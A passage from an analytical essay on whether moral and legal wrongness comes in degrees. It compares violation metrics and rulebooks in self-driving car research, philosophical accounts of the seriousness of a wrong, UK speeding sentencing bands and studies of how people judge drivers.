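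Of the three views, this one is the most damaging to V. If Peterson is right, V is neither simply true nor simply false of some acts, and a violation marker would need at least a third value. Suppose a driver does 60 to get a friend with a broken arm to hospital, although the law makes no exception for her. We can say that she broke the speed limit and did what her friend needed, without claiming that she did either only partly, though it is also natural to call her act a bit right and a bit wrong. When a mixed verdict comes from two considerations, a separate yes or no for each may be enough.

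Some mixed verdicts are different. Peterson discusses Tom Dougherty's example of how late a noisy party may go on. The noise is clearly not wrong at 8 pm and clearly wrong at 3 am, but at midnight it may be indeterminate whether it is wrong. Dougherty treats this as vagueness, whereas Peterson's hypothesis also allows for a middle category with sharp edges. The residents can settle the question by agreeing on a time, and lawmakers do much the same when they replace "drive at a reasonable speed" with a limit of 50. V therefore fits the speed limit better than the duty to drive reasonably. Peterson doubts that a convention could settle something like abortion, where people disagree about much more than where to draw a line.

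### Tall, full and dirty

English grammar gives some support to both sides. We can say "more wrong", but "righter" is not a word. Sinhababu doesn't think this matters much, since Croatian has ordinary words for "righter" and "rightest". The philosopher Julia Driver proposed another test, based on how we double words that have degrees, as in "is it hot hot?" She allows that "wrong wrong" may be acceptable, perhaps to distinguish murder from jaywalking, but finds "right right" odd. Sinhababu replies with a case in which two people each save a drowning child, one by throwing a life preserver and the other by jumping into a stormy sea. The first might call his own act "right, but not right right". Even if he would, the weak thesis is compatible with comparisons between wrongs.

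Linguists distinguish adjectives by where on a scale they start to apply. "Tall" applies above some point in the middle that depends on context, while "full" and "dirty" depend on an end of the scale. A glass is full only at the top of its scale. Any dirt at all makes a shirt dirty, yet one dirty shirt can be dirtier than another. If "wrong" works like "dirty", it can be all-or-nothing and still have degrees, which is also how a violation metric is structured.

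Faroldi and Soria Ruiz (2017), in *The Scale Structure of Moral Adjectives*, tried the standard tests on words such as "ethical", "cruel" and "despicable", with mixed results:

| Test | Ordinary adjectives | Moral adjectives | Suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can something have a little of the property without counting as having it? | A man who is not tall has some height; a door that is ajar is open | An act that is not cruel can have some degree of cruelty | Like "tall" |
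| Does "slightly" sound natural? | "Slightly dirty" does; "slightly clean" doesn't | "Slightly unethical" does; "slightly ethical" doesn't | Like "dirty" |
| Does a comparison group move the standard? | "Tall for a five-year-old" lowers it | "Generous for a miser" doesn't | Unlike "tall" |

They conclude, tentatively, that moral adjectives are like "tall" but have a fixed threshold and several dimensions. "Slightly unethical" would then mean "unethical in some respect". If "a bit wrong" is similar, people who use it may mean that an act was wrong in one respect, which is weaker than Peterson's claim. The fixed threshold also counts a little against Sinhababu's comparison with tall buildings, though he was thinking of the alternatives open to an agent rather than phrases like "for a miser".

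Faroldi and Soria Ruiz did not test "wrong" itself, but one of their tests can be adapted to it. It is odd to say that a shirt is dirtier than a jacket although the shirt isn't dirty. They found a similar sentence with "despicable" strained but not impossible. "Speeding is more wrong than littering, although speeding isn't wrong" sounds at least as bad as the sentence about the shirt. One example is little evidence, but it suggests that calling one act "more wrong" than another presupposes that the first is wrong, as we would expect from the weak thesis.

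## Recording that a norm was broken separately from how badly

Engineers who program self-driving cars have adopted something close to the weak thesis, on which an act is either wrong or not, but some wrongs are more serious than others. They did so because a car sometimes has to break one traffic rule to keep another, so its software must take into account which rules each possible route breaks, by how much, and which rules matter most. On this intermediate view, each norm has a yes-or-no verdict, a violation metric and a priority.

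### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe the version that nuTonomy used for its cars. They define a rule as a violation metric, a function from traces to non-negative numbers, with zero for compliance. (The traces include the movements of everyone in the scene, not only the car's.) They require nothing else of the function, remarking that "any scalar function will do".

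For a speed limit of 45 km/h they consider three such functions:

- 0 if the car's speed is always below 45, and 1 otherwise
- the time that the car spends above 45
- that time multiplied by the amount by which the car's top speed exceeds 45.

They call the 0-or-1 version naïve because a car may have to break the limit for a greater cause, and this score then gives it no guidance. Once the car has exceeded 45, the score stays at 1 however fast it goes and for however long. Scoring the time above 45 gives the car a reason to slow down again, and multiplying that time by the largest excess gives it a reason to speed by less. But although a minute at 50 scores 300 and a second at 80 scores 35, a drive that includes both scores 61 × 35 = 2,135, as if the car had driven at 80 for all 61 seconds.

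Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the severity of a collision by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone will at least brake first. Even if every possible trace is terrible, their framework requires the car to choose the least terrible one.

A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a preorder, a ranking that can tie two rules or leave them unranked against each other. Under the rulebook, a trace x is at least as good as a trace y if, for every rule that x breaks more than y does, x breaks some higher-ranked rule less than y does. When the rules form a single line from most to least important, this is the lexicographic order.

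In one of their examples, an obstacle blocks the car's lane and the car has four possible routes:

| Route | Blocked? | Leaves its lane? | Too close to the obstacle? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

Getting past the obstacle ranks highest and taking a short route ranks lowest. Staying in lane and keeping clear of the obstacle come in between, and the rulebook does not rank them against each other. Every other route is therefore better than a, and c is better than d because it is shorter. But b cannot be compared with c or d, so the engineers may choose either b or c. The best route becomes b if a regulator later ranks staying in lane above keeping clear, and c if the regulator ranks them the other way.

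Rulebooks avoid the problem of comparing km/h with metres because the definition only compares two traces' scores on the same rule. Changing the unit or squaring every score doesn't change the ranking of traces. The problem returns when two rules share a rank. Censi and colleagues let engineers merge such rules into one by adding their scores with positive weights, which act as exchange rates between the rules' units.

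The ranking would also stay the same if someone added 5 to all of a rule's scores, so it doesn't show which scores are zero, meaning compliance, and which are positive, meaning violation. A car choosing a route needs only the ranking, but a court deciding whether the car committed an offence needs to know whether the score is above zero.

Censi and colleagues handle fault with extra rules. Suppose the car must either hit an obstacle in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. They rank the rule against collisions that are the car's fault above the rule against collisions that others cause, so the car stays in its lane. Both rules can use the same measure of damage, because their ranks express the difference in fault.

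### A statement and three metrics

In a rulebook the verdict is only as good as the metric's zero. A car at exactly 45 violates the limit according to the 0-or-1 function, which requires speeds below 45, but it spends no time above 45 and so complies according to the other two. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, avoid relying on the metric in this way. Their rules consist of a statement that must be true at all times, which settles whether the car complied, and three metrics that run from 0 to 1:

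- The instantaneous metric measures how badly the car breaks the rule at one moment, with respect to one road user or object.
- The instance metric combines those scores over the whole trace, still for one road user or object.
- The total metric combines the results for everyone and everything the rule concerns.

The rule about keeping clear of pedestrians requires a distance that grows with the car's speed. Suppose it is 3 metres at the car's present speed and would be 10 metres at its top speed. The instantaneous score is the shortfall in metres divided by 10, then squared. If the car gets as close as 1 metre to one pedestrian and 2 metres to another, the scores at those moments are (2/10)² = 0.04 and (1/10)² = 0.01. The instance score for each pedestrian is the score at the worst moment. The total is the square root of the average instance score, here √0.025, or about 0.16.

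If the car had met only the first pedestrian, its total would have been √0.04, or 0.2, so passing a second person too closely improved its score. This can't distort a planner's comparison of routes through the same scene, because the number of pedestrians is the same for each. But it would mislead a court that used the totals to compare two drivers on different days.

Xiao and colleagues say that STL's robustness degree inspired their metrics. Like STL, the metrics compare measured quantities with thresholds, and every statement has an implicit "always". But they give all compliant traces a score of zero, as any violation metric does, and Xiao and colleagues choose a method of combining scores to suit each rule. The score for distance from pedestrians depends on the worst moment, while the score for speeding is the square root of the average squared excess over the drive. They object that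 scores taken directly from a logic capture only the worst case and are not differentiable, which makes them unusable for controlling a car with realistic dynamics. For the controller, they cover the outlines of vehicles with disks, because the distance between two disks changes smoothly, unlike the distance between two rectangles.

The method compares two traces by the most important rule that each one breaks. The trace whose rule ranks lower is better. If the rules rank equally, the trace with the smaller score is better, and if the scores are also equal, the traces count as equivalent, whatever lesser rules either one breaks. A rulebook would go on to compare the lesser rules. In one example, lane keeping and the speed limit share a rank, so the method compares a score for one directly with a score for the other, and the result depends on how the designer scaled them.

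They also use these comparisons to pass or fail a trace after the event. A trace fails if it breaks a rule and the software can find a better trace. Otherwise it passes. In one test, a parked car, a moving car and a pedestrian make it impossible to keep every required distance without dropping below the minimum speed. A trace that the researchers had sketched by hand broke only the minimum speed rule, with a score of 0.682, but it failed because the software found a better one, which scored 0.539.

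The better trace also breaks the minimum speed limit, so a car can violate a rule and still pass. Passing means roughly that the car could not have done better, which is more like having an excuse than complying. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) notes that early work on traffic law used deontic logic to represent obligations that a driver may sometimes violate with justification. The pass/fail test does something similar with numbers. Xiao and colleagues worry that the test is too harsh, since a trace fails if even a slightly better one exists, and they suggest adding a "provisional pass".

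Complying with a norm is easily confused with doing one's best to comply. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), the longer version of this work, describes a rule's statement as something that the car should satisfy "to the greatest extent possible". If that were the norm, the trace that scored 0.539 would have complied with it. But under the definition, any positive score is still a violation. This is the better reading, because drivers who stay below a minimum speed limit break it even if they get as near to it as they can.

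### Five scores for speeding

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) collects 19 objectives for self-driving cars into a benchmark. Most have a logical formula, which determines whether the car broke the rule, and a violation score, which measures how badly. For a speed limit, the score is the square of the largest amount by which the car exceeded it.

The table below applies the published metrics to three two-hour drives on a street with a speed limit of 45 km/h. The driver drives at 40 km/h whenever she isn't speeding. The metric of Xiao and colleagues is calculated with a top speed of 180 km/h for the car.

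| Metric | An hour at 51 | A second at 70 | An hour at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 (Censi and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Seconds above the limit (Censi and colleagues) | 3,600 | 1 | 3,600 |
| Seconds times largest excess (Censi and colleagues) | 21,600 | 25 | 90,000 |
| Root mean square of the excess (Xiao and colleagues) | 0.024 | 0.0016 | 0.098 |
| Largest excess, squared (Chang and colleagues) | 36 | 625 | 625 |

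All five metrics give all three drives a positive score, so each driver broke the limit under every metric. Every metric also scores the hour at 70 at least as high as the other two drives, but the metrics differ on how those two compare. An hour at 51 is about 14 times as bad as a second at 70 under Xiao and colleagues' metric, while the second at 70 is 17 times as bad under Chang and colleagues' metric. A legislator who keeps the verdict separate from the score can change the metric without changing who has broken the law.

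Chang and colleagues also had to adapt STL robustness for some rules. To measure how far a car has strayed off the road, they start with the area of the car that is off the road. Once the whole car is off, this area is the same whether the car is one metre from the road or a hundred, so they add the square of the car's distance from the road.

### A weight for each broken rule

To find faults in driving software, Chang and colleagues use a cruder number, taken from earlier work by some of the same researchers. Each rule has a weight of 2 to the power m, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. A trace's "error value" is the sum of the weights of the rules it breaks, regardless of how badly it breaks them.

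Their example has four rules. The highest-ranked rule, avoiding collisions, has three rules below it, so its weight is 2³ = 8. The next has two below it, so its weight is 2² = 4. The other two share the lowest rank, so each has a weight of 2⁰ = 1. A car that collides with something and also leaves too little room on its right breaks the highest rule and one of the lowest, so its error value is 8 + 1 = 9.

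Powers of two ensure that breaking a higher rule always counts for more than breaking all the rules below it. In the example, the three lower rules add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, which is less than 8. In general, suppose a rule has k rules below it. Counting from the lowest up, the first of these has no rules below it, the second has at most one, the third at most two, and so on. Their weights are therefore at most 1, 2, 4, ..., 2ᵏ⁻¹, which add up to 2ᵏ − 1, one less than the weight of the rule above them. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 instead, breaking the two middle rules would count for 5, more than the 4 for a collision.

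The error value depends on which rules are broken, not on how badly. This is almost the reverse of a rulebook's ranking, which depends on the amounts of violation and not on the line at zero between compliance and violation. Suppose one car nudges a bollard at walking pace and also leaves too little room on its right, while another hits a cyclist at 50 km/h and breaks no other rule. If a single rule covers all collisions, the first car has an error value of 9 and the second a value of 8, so the first ranks as worse. A rulebook that scored collisions by their energy would rank the second car as worse on the collision rule alone, without comparing the cars on clearance.

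Engineers testing software still learn more from the error value than from a count of failures. Chang and colleagues tested two driving programs in simulation, a rule-based planner and one that had learned by trial and error. In ordinary traffic without pedestrians or cyclists, the planner broke at least one rule in 76.6% of runs and the learned program in 96.9%, but their average error values were close, at 0.127 and 0.134 on a scale where breaking every rule scores 1. The planner evidently broke rules in fewer runs, but in those runs it broke more important rules or more of them at once.

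### Seriousness in the AI Act

Lawmakers also separate the fact of a failure from its seriousness. *Article 36* of the EU AI Act covers notified bodies, the organisations that national authorities designate to assess whether high-risk AI systems comply with the Act. Under paragraph 4, if an authority has sufficient reason to think that a body no longer meets the requirements for notified bodies or is failing in its obligations, it must investigate without delay and let the body give its views. If it concludes that the body has failed in either way, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, "depending on the seriousness of the failure".

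Once the authority concludes that there has been a failure, it must act, however minor the failure is. The seriousness of the failure guides its choice between three responses. A body that only just meets the requirements keeps its designation in full. This wording is current, since the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force in July 2026, did not change this article. The text on EUR-Lex amends Articles 28, 29 and 30, and the next article it amends is Article 40.

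Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, class Article 36(4) as a contrary-to-duty obligation with two agents, because the notified body's failure creates a duty for the authority. They also suggest fuzzy logic for phrases elsewhere in the Act, such as "to the extent to which", that seem to be true to a degree. Article 36(4) needs a yes or no about the failure, rather than a degree of truth, and a separate scale for its seriousness, as a rulebook does. The Act supplies no metric for that scale and leaves it to the authority's judgement.

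### The designer's judgement

A critic could accept the separation and still complain that a violation metric is just the designer's opinion written as a number. Censi and colleagues' definition doesn't require the number to reflect seriousness, so a function that gives a fatal collision 1 and a scratched bumper 100 is a valid rule. The formulas for the Privacy Act and the measures for the unfinished bridge had the same weakness, since somebody had to work out what mattered before writing them.

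Chang and colleagues tested how much such choices matter, using 92 traffic scenarios in which people had said which of two traces they preferred. Their rulebook agreed with people about 81% of the time. Adding up all the failures to keep clear of other vehicles, instead of counting only the worst, changed 6 of the rulebook's preferences. Requiring only the centre of the car to be on the correct side of the road, instead of the whole car, changed 69. In these tests, how a violation was defined affected the preferences more than how it was graded, but this may be because the rule about the correct side ranks higher and so settles more comparisons.

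Defenders of violation metrics can admit that the number is a judgement but argue that writing it down lets other people check it. Censi and colleagues say that priorities should ideally come from national regulations, after public discussion. Two published metrics, for example, contain mistakes that readers can easily spot because neither metric matches the rule printed next to it. Xiao and colleagues' rule for smooth driving sets a maximum acceleration, but the printed metric subtracts the wrong way round, so it counts gentle driving as a violation and harsh driving as compliant. Chang and colleagues require a minimum time to collision with other vehicles, but the printed score measures acceleration, apparently because someone copied it from the rule above.

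The reply has limits. Censi and colleagues allow engineers to learn a metric from data, and a learned function may be much harder to read than "seconds above the limit". They also say that their published examples are illustrative, not the precise specification in nuTonomy's cars, so the public could not inspect the judgements those cars acted on. Even people who can read a metric may disagree about it. In the data Chang and colleagues used, a typical individual's preferences matched the majority's only about 84% of the time.

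Some disagreements show how to improve a rulebook. In one scenario, several pedestrians walk up close to the car, and the default rulebook favours swerving to restore the required distance. Most people preferred the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had closed the gap. The clearance metric measures only distance, so it doesn't capture who closed the gap. Chang and colleagues suggest distinguishing violations that the car initiates from those that others initiate, as Censi and colleagues had already done for collisions.

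## Does a smaller deviation mean a lesser wrong?

If a metric ignores whether the car or the pedestrian closed the gap between them, designers can correct it once somebody points out the fault. But they can't say in general when a smaller deviation is a lesser wrong without knowing what makes one wrong more serious than another.

### Saving six people instead of ten

Hurka's account in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right* starts from W. D. Ross's idea that several features of an act can count for or against it. Breaking a promise counts a little against an act, and killing someone counts a great deal. Ross called these considerations prima facie duties, and an act is wrong if the duties against it outweigh the duties in its favour. If an act violates one duty and fulfils no other, the wrong is as serious as the duty is strong.

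Many wrong acts also fulfil some duty. Suppose one act violates a duty of strength 10 and fulfils a duty of strength 6, while another violates a duty of strength 6 and fulfils a duty of strength 1. On what Hurka calls the absolute strength view, only the violated duty matters, so the first act is worse. On the gap view, we subtract the strength of the fulfilled duty from the strength of the violated one. The gaps are 4 and 5, so the second act is worse.

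Hurka favours the gap view for consequentialist duties, or duties to promote the good. Suppose you ought to save ten people from drowning, but you save only six because you don't want to miss the start of a television programme. On the absolute strength view, your wrong is as serious as if you had saved nobody. On the gap view, you get credit for the six, and only the other four count against you. A robustness degree would score the rule "save at least ten" in the same way, giving −4 to a trace in which you save six.

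The gap has to be measured in lives rather than as the proportion of the duty left undone. Otherwise, as Hurka notes, giving someone one sweet instead of two would be more seriously wrong than saving six lives instead of ten. A designer who turns every shortfall into a percentage to make different norms comparable would get this result.

Hurka treats deontological duties, such as the duties not to kill or steal, differently from duties to promote the good. Suppose a doctor kills a homeless man and uses his organs to save five patients. Saving five people fulfils a strong duty, so on the gap view this killing should be much less serious than others. Hurka doesn't think it is, and he expects a court would impose the standard punishment for murder with only minor mitigation. But the absolute strength view has a problem too, because it makes killing one person to save five as bad as killing one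 to save two. Hurka therefore proposes a mixed view for these duties, which gives some weight to both the strength of the violated duty and the gap.

Suppose killing an innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least twenty others. The following table gives the seriousness of each killing in lives, so 20 means the killing is as bad as failing to save twenty people. The mixed view here gives equal weight to the other two.

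| People saved by killing one | Gap view (the deviation) | Absolute strength view | Mixed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 18 | 20 | 19 |
| 5 | 15 | 20 | 17.5 |
| 19 | 1 | 20 | 10.5 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the mixed view, a doctor who kills someone to save nineteen people, one short of the threshold, does something as bad as letting ten or eleven people die. Each further life he falls short adds only half a life to the seriousness of the killing. Hurka contrasts this with Derek Parfit's claim that killing someone to save one person too few would be only slightly wrong. Hurka offers the mixed view tentatively and admits he has no decisive argument against applying the gap view to every duty.

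Some philosophers write the exception into the duty, as in "do not kill, except to save at least twenty". The temporal-logic formulas for the speed limit treated emergencies the same way. Hurka objects that a duty of this form makes killing one person to save five no better than killing one to save two, because both acts simply violate it. A graded score can restore the difference if it counts how many fewer than twenty lives the doctor saved, which is a point in favour of quantitative semantics.

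### The difficulty of doing better

*Consequentialism with Wrongness Depending on the Difficulty of Doing Better* (Gustafsson 2016) considers only consequences and treats wrongness itself as a matter of degree, but its formula can also measure seriousness. If the best thing you could do is worth 100 units of value, doing something worth 99 is barely wrong and doing something worth 0 is very wrong. Gustafsson adds that an act is more wrong if it would have been easy to do better, by which he means easy to bring oneself to choose. A soldier who decided to throw himself on a landmine to save his comrades would probably succeed, but that decision is very hard to make.

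Each option gets an easiness between 0 (impossible) and 1 (no difficulty). If only one option is better than the act, the act's wrongness is the value lost multiplied by that option's easiness. Suppose two drivers each do 42 mph where the limit is 30, and in both cases slowing down would have been better by 10 units. The first could have slowed down easily (0.9). The second has an angry man hooting behind her and can hardly bring herself to slow down (0.2). Their speed logs are identical, but the wrongness is 9 for the first driver and 2 for the second.

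If there are several better options, Gustafsson goes through every level of value above what the agent achieved, finds how easy it was to reach at least that level, and adds up the results:

W(x) = ∫ e(z) dz, from z = V(x) to z = V(best)

Here V(x) is the value of what the agent did, V(best) is the value of the best option, and e(z) is the easiness of the easiest option worth at least z. Suppose someone does something worth 0 when she could have done something worth 1,000 with easiness 0.5. The wrongness of her act is 1,000 × 0.5 = 500. Now suppose she could also have done something worth 500 with easiness 0.99. Her act and its result are the same, but the wrongness rises to 500 × 0.99 + 500 × 0.5 = 745 because she could have achieved the first 500 units with almost no effort.

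An earlier formula by Björn Eriksson also depended on how easy the wrong act itself was. Gustafsson rejects this because two acts with equally good consequences could then differ in wrongness. In his example, both acts are worth 10 when the agent could have achieved 100, yet Eriksson's formula makes the harder one nine times as wrong.

Gustafsson also requires that a slight improvement in an act's consequences change its wrongness only slightly. Hurka's mixed view doesn't meet this condition, since saving a twentieth person reduces the seriousness of the killing from 10.5 to zero. This need not count against either view, because Gustafsson proposes the condition only for consequentialism. But because the views differ, a designer must decide, for each norm, whether the score should jump when somebody breaks it or rise smoothly from zero.

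### What a trace contains

A measure can take these grounds into account only if the designer records the relevant facts. A speed log contains only speeds, while the traces in a rulebook include the movements of everyone in the scene.

| Ground of seriousness | What a measure would need |
|---|---|
| Harm done | A record of the people affected, long enough to include their injuries |
| Risk of harm | A model of what else could have happened |
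| Importance of the duty | A weight or rank for the norm |
| Good done by the same act | A record of the other duties it fulfilled, and a weight for each |
| Difficulty of doing better | The available alternatives, and how hard it was to choose each one |
| Intention and knowledge | A record of the agent's state of mind |

Harm is the easiest of these to measure, and some rulebooks already measure it by the energy of a collision. The importance of a duty has to come from outside the trace, because a record of a car's movements doesn't show that pedestrians matter more than bollards. Software can work out which other routes were physically possible, as the pass/fail test of Xiao and colleagues did, but not how hard it would have been for a frightened driver to choose one of them.

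Hurka points out that, on many views, intention and knowledge affect how much blame a person deserves rather than how serious the wrong was. Someone who kills out of sadistic hatred is more blameworthy than someone who kills out of excessive anger at injustice, but the killing need not be a more serious wrong. The same goes for culpable ignorance and duress. If this is right, a measure of seriousness can leave out whether a driver noticed the sign, even though a court would have to consider it when sentencing her.

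One could say the same about difficulty, since the driver with the man hooting behind her is under something like mild duress. Gustafsson counts difficulty towards wrongness itself because every plausible moral theory already ignores options so hard as to be impossible, and he thinks it natural to give less weight to very hard ones.

### Bridges, stop lines and empty motorways

Two violations can deviate from a rule by the same amount even though one is a worse wrong. Suppose two drivers each overrun a stop line by half a metre, one at an empty junction at night and the other at a crossing where a child has just stepped off the kerb. Measured in metres from the line, both violations score −0.5. The designer can give them different scores by also measuring the distance to the child, but then the score no longer depends only on the rule about the line.

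A tiny deviation can also be a grave wrong. For example, a bridge might have exactly 4.50 metres of headroom and a sign that prohibits anything taller. A driver who knows his bus is 4.52 metres high takes it under the bridge anyway, with passengers on the top deck. He has exceeded the limit by two centimetres, less than half of one per cent. The doctor who kills one person to save nineteen is a similar case, but the threshold is moral rather than physical.

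A large deviation may harm nobody. Suppose a woman drives at 130 mph at four in the morning on an empty, straight motorway with a limit of 70, and a man drives at 42 mph in a crowded street with a limit of 30. Her excess of 60 mph is five times his, but many people would think he did the more serious wrong. She is still to blame for the risk she took, since she couldn't be sure that no car had broken down ahead, and that is a reason to measure the risk as well as the excess.

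Deviation is a much better guide when everything else stays the same. If the same driver had gone down the same street at 45 mph instead of 35, she would have needed more room to stop and would have hit anyone in her way harder. If her duty, her intentions and the difficulty of slowing down were unchanged, the larger deviation from a limit of 30 would be the more serious wrong. The measure may still not show accurately how much more serious it is. Her excess trebles, from 5 to 15 mph, but the car's kinetic energy, which depends on the square of its speed, rises by only about 65%.

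Deviation can work fairly well for a car's software, which makes comparisons of this kind when it sets the car's speed on a particular street. It is less useful to a court, which has to compare offences that different people committed in different places.

### Twelve miles an hour over the limit

When sentencing speeding offences, courts in England and Wales start with how far the driver exceeded the limit and then adjust for other factors. The Sentencing Council's *Speeding (Revised 2017)*, which courts must follow unless doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice, sorts offences into three bands. Band A covers the smallest excesses, and the table gives the minimum speeds for Bands B and C. Fines start at 50% of weekly income in Band A, 100% in Band B and 150% in Band C.

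| Limit (mph) | Band B starts at | Band C starts at |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or 30 | 11 mph over | 21 mph over |
| 40 or 50 | 16 mph over | 26 mph over |
| 60 or 70 | 21 mph over | 31 mph over |

Driving at 42 mph in a 30 mph zone is therefore in Band B, while driving at 82 mph in a 70 mph zone is in Band A. Both drivers exceed the limit by 12 mph, so both have a robustness degree of −12, but the starting point for the fine is twice as high in the 30 mph zone. The driver there also faces four to six penalty points or a disqualification of 7 to 28 days, while the other driver would normally get three points.

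The bands don't follow the percentage by which a driver exceeds the limit. A driver doing 30 where the limit is 20 is 50% over and in Band A, while a driver doing 91 where the limit is 70 is only 30% over and in Band B. Neither miles per hour nor percentages give the Council's order, so someone had to decide where each band should start for each limit.

At any one limit, though, a higher speed never puts a driver in a lower band. In *Changes to fine levels for speeding* (2017), the Council explains that it raised the starting point for Band C from 100% of weekly income, the same as Band B, to 150% after people complained that the old guideline did not properly reflect how potential harm increases with speed. So the Council, too, uses deviation as a sign of danger.

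The bands are only a starting point. The guideline lists factors that make an offence more serious, and in some cases the court may move outside the range for the band. Many of these are facts that a sufficiently detailed trace could include:

- bad weather or a poor road surface
- heavy traffic, or many pedestrians nearby
- a location such as the road outside a school
- passengers, a heavy load or a trailer.

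Previous convictions also make an offence more serious, especially if they are recent and for similar offences, and so does offending while on bail. A score computed from a single drive cannot reflect the driver's history. A genuine emergency counts in her favour, but she is still guilty. This is roughly what the gap view recommends, since the good she was trying to do is weighed against the duty she violated.

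The guideline repeatedly warns courts against double counting. An engineer could easily make this mistake by adding one penalty for driving near a school and another for the number of pedestrians, which would count the same children twice. Like the robustness degree, the bands depend on a single speed and not on how long the driver kept it up. The list of factors isn't exhaustive, though, so a court could take the time into account.

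The fine is a poor measure of seriousness because drivers in the same band can pay very different amounts, depending on their incomes, and the law caps the fine at £1,000, or £2,500 on a motorway. Courts use this scale often. Wolcke (2026), in *Speed Limit Offences (Speeding)*, reports 214,086 convictions in 2025, with fines of £250 or less in over 60% of them.

### How people judge drivers

Chang and colleagues tested their rulebook on traffic scenarios from *The Reasonable Crowd*, by Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021). Helou's team simulated 576 drives through the 92 scenarios and recruited 65 people online, each with more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America. These participants watched pairs of videos showing two different drives through the same scenario, and picked the more reasonable one. They made 40,560 judgements about 1,682 pairs. Experts had separately written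 14 driving rules, each with a violation score.

In one pair of drives, 33 of 34 people preferred the one with the larger violation. Both cars passed too close to pedestrians in the road, but the car with the smaller violation was going much faster. The rule already required more room at higher speeds, and Helou and colleagues concluded that it should have required even more.

Two other pairs show different faults. In one, the scoring rule recorded a violation where people saw nothing wrong. The car stayed in its lane as it passed a pedestrian who was off the road, and all 14 people preferred this to a drive in which it changed lanes to give him more room. In the other pair, the size of the deviation mattered more to people than the rank of the rule. All 14 preferred a car that strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road to one that passed much too close to a vehicle on its right, although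 the experts had ranked keeping to the correct side as more important.

A jerky drive can be unreasonable without wronging anybody, so "more reasonable" does not quite mean "less seriously wrong". The videos also made speed and comfort hard to judge, and gave no reason the driver might be in a hurry.

Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025), in *Morality on the road*, looked at reasons and character instead. They gave 274 philosophers short stories about drivers. In one, a parent who is late for the school run comes to a yellow light. Across versions of the story, the parent is caring or abusive, stops at the light or speeds up to beat the red, and arrives on time or has a minor accident. The philosophers rated how acceptable the parent's conduct was, from 1 to 10.

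Keeping the rule raised the average rating by 2.73 points and a good outcome raised it by 1.08, with the effect of character in between. Drivers of good character who broke the rule scored almost the same (4.59) as drivers of bad character who kept it (4.67). A traffic-law monitor would record a violation for the first group but not the second. Some caution is needed because one of the two stories in the study had little effect on people's ratings.

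A newer study got a different result for rule-breaking. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) gave similar stories to 457 professional ethicists. About half read the stories, and the rest watched them as animated videos. Good character raised ratings by 2.39 points overall. Viewers rated drivers who kept the rule 1.66 points higher than drivers who broke it, but readers rated the drivers who kept it 1.37 points lower. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that readers may have imagined circumstances that made the violation seem reasonable. They also showed immersive videos to 146 students, and across both experiments character had a more consistent effect than rule-keeping or outcome.

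These ratings are an imperfect measure of seriousness. Someone who objects to what an abusive parent did at a traffic light may be objecting to the parent, and Hurka warns that responses such as blame reflect both the seriousness of a wrong and the state of mind behind it. The ratings may also reflect luck in the outcome, since two drivers can take the same risk and only one have an accident. In both studies the driver either broke the rule or didn't, so neither shows how judgements change with the size of a violation.

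### Fitting a metric to people's judgements

If a metric disagrees with people's judgements, a designer can train a new one on those judgements. Helou and colleagues trained several kinds of model to predict, from the 14 violation scores, which of two drives the crowd would find more reasonable. The simplest model computes a weighted sum of the differences in the scores. It learns the weights from the crowd's judgements, so the data determine how much each rule counts relative to the others.

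The models' accuracy ranged from 76% for a single decision tree to 82% for a random forest, which takes a vote among many trees. The experts' rulebook reached 79% on the pairs it could rank. The random forest did nearly as well as a typical person. It was right about 93% of the time when people were nearly unanimous, but only about 61% when they were evenly split, where there may be no settled opinion to predict.

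Better data could therefore correct many of the faults described above. A designer could make the required distance from pedestrians increase faster with speed, or include the weather and the traffic, as the sentencing guideline does. But any function of the trace gives identical traces the same score. If two drivers' traces match, training cannot make their scores differ, even if only one of them was frightened or knew the limit.

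High average accuracy can also hide serious mistakes. In one pair, the car hits either a pedestrian or another vehicle, and 29 out of 34 people thought hitting the vehicle was more reasonable. The random forest and the weighted sum both chose hitting the pedestrian. Only about 14% of the pairs involved a collision, and the training gave those pairs no extra weight. Helou and colleagues consider it an advantage of the rulebook that it always ranks a collision as worse than any lesser violation, whatever the data contain.

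A fitted score would no longer measure deviation. A robustness degree of −12 mph means the driver would have kept to the limit if she had gone 12 mph slower, whereas a fitted score predicts how a certain group of people would judge her driving. If the designer trained it on magistrates' sentences instead, it would predict sentences. If most people in the training data thought speeding hardly mattered, the score would treat speeding as trivial and still accurately measure their opinion.

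## What graded scores do with permissions and with duties that follow a violation

A metric for a duty grades violations, so it has nothing to grade in a permission, which cannot be violated. Duties that follow a violation raise a different problem, because a score for the whole trace has to reflect what an agent does after breaking a rule.

### Breaking a permission by 5 km/h

In the traditional scheme, an ambulance crew's permission to exceed 50 km/h means that keeping to 50 is not obligatory. Suppose a designer writes the obligation as the STL formula G(50 − v ≥ 0) and treats "not obligatory" as the negation of that formula. Negation reverses the sign of a robustness score, and *On-Line Monitoring for Temporal Logic Robustness* (2014) uses the same rule for systems that are still running. A crew whose speed peaks at 45 km/h scores +5 for the obligation, so it scores −5 for the permission.

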